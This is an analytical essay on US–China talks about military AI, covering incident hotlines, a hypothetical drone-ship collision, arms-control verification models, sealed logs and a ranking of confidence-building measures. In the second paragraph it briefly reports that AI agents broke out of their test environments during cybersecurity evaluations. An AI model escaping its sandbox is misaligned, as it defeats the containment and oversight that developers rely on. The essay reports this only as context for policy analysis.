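Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS urged Trump to extend talks about AI from nuclear to conventional weapons. They wanted the two militaries to discuss what should happen if an AI system attacks the wrong computer network, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. They hoped these discussions would help officials tell accidents from intended attacks. Common standards might come later. They acknowledged that China had a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but they still considered military AI the easiest AI issue for the two countries to make progress on.

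Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security shared much of this concern. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of these talks since October 2019. In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian warned that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. That worry became more credible in the summer of 2026, when four leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that agents had broken out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, according to CNAS.

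Sun Chenghao, writing in the same collection, was more cautious than Stokes and Remler about military talks. He thought the two governments should build on principles they had already accepted, such as human control of nuclear weapons, before starting detailed military dialogue or technical cooperation. He saw more room for cooperation on civilian AI, partly because mutual transparency about strategic weapons would be hard to achieve soon.

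Qi proposed a narrower incident channel that officials would use to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, spreading or faked by someone else. They would leave blame for later. A first message might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, any signs of deception by a third party, and the steps taken to contain the problem. A government could send most of that within an hour without explaining how its software works.

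### A collision at night

If a Chinese uncrewed patrol vessel struck an American destroyer in the South China Sea and injured four sailors, Beijing might report a steering malfunction. American officials would need to know whether the PLA had ordered the collision, the vessel's software had started a blocking maneuver without an order, or the rudder had jammed.

| Question | Why China might not answer fully | Could the United States check? |
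|---|---|---|
| Was anyone aboard? | Little reason | Yes, with cameras or from the wreck |
| Was it steering itself? | The answer would show whether jamming its radio could stop it | Not readily |
| What was it programmed to do near a warship? | An enemy could use the answer to provoke or avoid it | Only by watching many encounters |
| Did something fail? | The fault may affect every vessel of the type | Partly |

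The two middle answers are also on Shugart's list of things that outsiders can't easily verify. He considered position, speed, markings and radio broadcasts much better subjects for an agreement.

The United States would have secrets too. Publishing the destroyer's radar recording would reveal how well its radar tracks small boats. The destroyer might also have been jamming satellite navigation nearby, in which case Beijing's claim of a malfunction would be true, but American jamming would have caused it. Shugart recommended that both sides agree not to blind uncrewed vehicles' navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, which would at least make this kind of accident less likely. If an American drone ship hit a Chinese frigate, the two governments would have the same secrets with the roles reversed.

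Lawfare pointed out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its owner planned. A collision at sea leaves some evidence. A jammed rudder should produce a steady turn, so a vessel that changed course three times to follow the destroyer's turns probably had working steering. A navy that really feared a steering fault would also probably keep similar vessels in port until engineers had found it, so normal patrols the next morning would make its claim of a fault less believable.

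Repeated claims would be more revealing, but only if the two sides shared enough data. Suppose faults occur at random and these vessels spend 5 percent of their time close to American warships. If the whole fleet had three faults in a year, the chance of all three happening near an American ship would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so they would look deliberate. But the Americans would see only the faults that happened near them. If the fleet had 60 faults that year, three near American ships would be the number expected by chance. China could clear itself by reporting all 60, but doing so would show a likely enemy how unreliable its vessels are.

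Some incidents don't need this kind of investigation. In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. Shugart doubted that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this, because these measures help only governments that want to avoid an incident.

### When inspection exposes too much

China's choice about the 60 faults is a small example of what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers the main obstacle to arms control. The paper argues that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are rare, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look. But inspectors may also see other things, so inspection has to be close enough to deter cheating without being so close that the inspecting side would gain more from exploiting what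 it learns than from keeping the agreement.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. A somewhat simplified version of the condition that deters cheating, which leaves out the discounting of future gains, is

L × (s + (1 − s) × m) ≥ s × G − c.

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is the value of success, and c is the cost of trying. L is the largest reward that the other state can offer for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. It discovers cheating if the new weapons appear or if monitoring catches an unfinished attempt. Monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability m.

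Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 0.2, G is 40, c is 1.2 and L is 10. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 40 − 1.2 = 6.8. If m is 0.6, the expected penalty is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 6.8, which equals the gain, so 0.6 is the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating. If the two states will accept inspection only up to 0.4, because closer inspection would expose their forces to attack, no deal is possible.

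Suppose the two states instead consider a more modest promise, to notify each other of uncrewed patrols. Breaking it is worth less, say 24. The expected gain from cheating falls to 3.6, and the level of monitoring needed falls to 0.2. Both states can accept that much monitoring, and radar and satellites may provide it without inspectors.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. They tested the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of revealing military weakness. The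 most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary spying.

The trade-off is probably worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expected it to be worst for governments that control the press and keep many other secrets, since inspectors have more to discover there. According to Shugart, some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms-control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. He also noted that China tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. In a Chinese review of Cold War practice translated by CSIS, an analyst named Ge likewise recommended private channels, roughly equal concessions, and cooperation in other areas first.

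### Why AI is a difficult case

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and they will see more information unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

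| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements fairly easy | Warships: agreements possible with little inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with close inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Of the technologies there, only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has serious verification problems. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration thought that inspections close enough to distinguish repair craft from weapons would reveal too much about American satellites.

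Military AI seems to belong in the same category, because so much of it is dual-use and both countries want it in almost every part of their armed forces. An inspector checking whether targeting software always waited for a person's approval might have to examine the command network, the target database and the weapons connected to it. She could learn which camouflaged trucks the software misses, which is much more useful to an enemy than knowing whether it waits for approval.

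A technology can move between these categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed missile freeze failed partly over inspections. Later the Soviets put their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. American analysts could then tell the two apart, and in the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could try something similar with drones by keeping armed models visibly different from unarmed ones, but this would not help with checking the software inside.

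### Methods of checking

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the huge computing centers that train advanced models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. They cautioned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices.

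Such methods suit a rule about training runs that use thousands of advanced chips, but they suit weapons software much less well, because a program that recognizes ships can be small enough to train on a few chips. A chip monitor might also record how much computing someone did without revealing what it was for. Neither military is likely to let the other's devices near its classified computers.

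| Method | What it could show | Suitability for secret military software |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, cameras and satellites | Where a machine went and what it did | Good, since the owner need not cooperate |
| Sealed logs | That nobody changed a record after an incident | Fairly good |
| Witnessed tests | How one copy of the software behaves | Limited |
| Chip monitoring | How much computing took place | Poor |
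| Inspection of code and training data | How the software selects targets | Very poor, because it exposes weaknesses |

Sealed logs could help investigate the collision. A vessel would record its commands and sensor readings, and every minute it would broadcast a hash, a short code computed from that minute's record. Changing even one letter of the record would change the hash, but the hash reveals nothing useful about the record. After the collision, China could release the last five minutes of the record, and American engineers could confirm that its hashes matched those they had received at the time. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the record afterwards, but not that it was accurate to begin with, since a navy that planned to ram a ship could program the vessel to log a steering fault first. Even so, officials would have to prepare the false record before the collision, which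 is harder than inventing a story the next day.

Witnessed tests have a different weakness, which is that the owner could install different software the same evening. If observers watched a vessel avoid other ships in about 300 independent trials without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident that it failed less than 1 percent of the time in those conditions, but only with the software that was tested. Tests are therefore better evidence that a navy can build a safe vessel than that the vessels it deploys are safe.

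### Which measures are most feasible

This ranking puts first the measures that reveal little, that the other side can check, and that rivals have already accepted. Limits on use would probably do the most good if they worked, but they come last because they are so hard to check.

| Rank | Measure | What it reveals | Can the other side check it? | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notifications | Time and place of an activity | Usually, with radar and satellites | The United States and Russia for missile launches, and China with Russia |
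| 2 | Hotlines | Only what the caller says | Only whether someone answers | The United States and China, with a mixed record |
| 3 | Markings | That a machine is uncrewed or armed | Paint and signals yes, autonomy no | No US–Chinese agreement on autonomy |
| 4 | Exchanged doctrine | Official policy | Partly, by comparing it with behavior | The United States and China since 2014, voluntarily |
| 5 | Shared test methods | How a military looks for faults | Hardly | No US–Chinese military agreement |
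| 6 | Limits on use | What a military has given up | Places yes, software no | Both presidents, for nuclear decisions |

Notifications have the best record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile launches, and the arrangement with Russia still works, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. China is not among the 145 member states of an international code that includes launch notices. A notice that ten uncrewed vessels will patrol a certain area next week would be harder to check, because small vessels are easier to hide than a missile launch, but it would still warn a destroyer's captain what to expect.

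Hotlines are inexpensive and reveal almost no information, but an angry government may refuse to answer. Under the US–Chinese rules for crisis calls, officials are supposed to discuss every proposed call at their annual meeting, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, which helps because each refusal should at least lead to a conversation.

Markings would need careful design. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal, and that "levels of autonomy" are often murky. A light indicating that nobody is aboard is clear and easy to check, but one indicating that the vessel is steering itself could be false and might invite a rival to test how the vessel reacts.

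Exchanged doctrine ranks below markings because it reveals little about a particular machine, even though the two governments already have a procedure for exchanging it. Sharing test methods raises the harder question of whether a government wants its rival's AI to work. Better testing would make a Chinese drone less likely to ram an American ship in peacetime, but more likely to hit one in war. Horowitz and Scharre thought governments could reduce this risk by sharing how they organize tests while keeping the technical details secret. Qi also suggested limited sharing of test practices as a future possibility.

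Among limits on use, a ban on armed drones in an agreed area is the easiest to check, because each side can look for the other's drones. But it would help most where the two countries disagree about who has the right to be there, and either might see withdrawal as giving up a claim. A rule that drones must not select their own targets would avoid that problem by applying everywhere, but nobody could see whether a military was following it.

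Shugart suggested that the United States and its allies first adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems on their own, then add a few of those rules to the existing agreements with China, and only later negotiate a fuller set. Either side could suspend most of the rules at any time. That makes them easier to accept, but Shugart admitted that one or both sides might set them aside in a serious crisis. He thought the rules would be most useful before a crisis, by preventing a collision that could start one.
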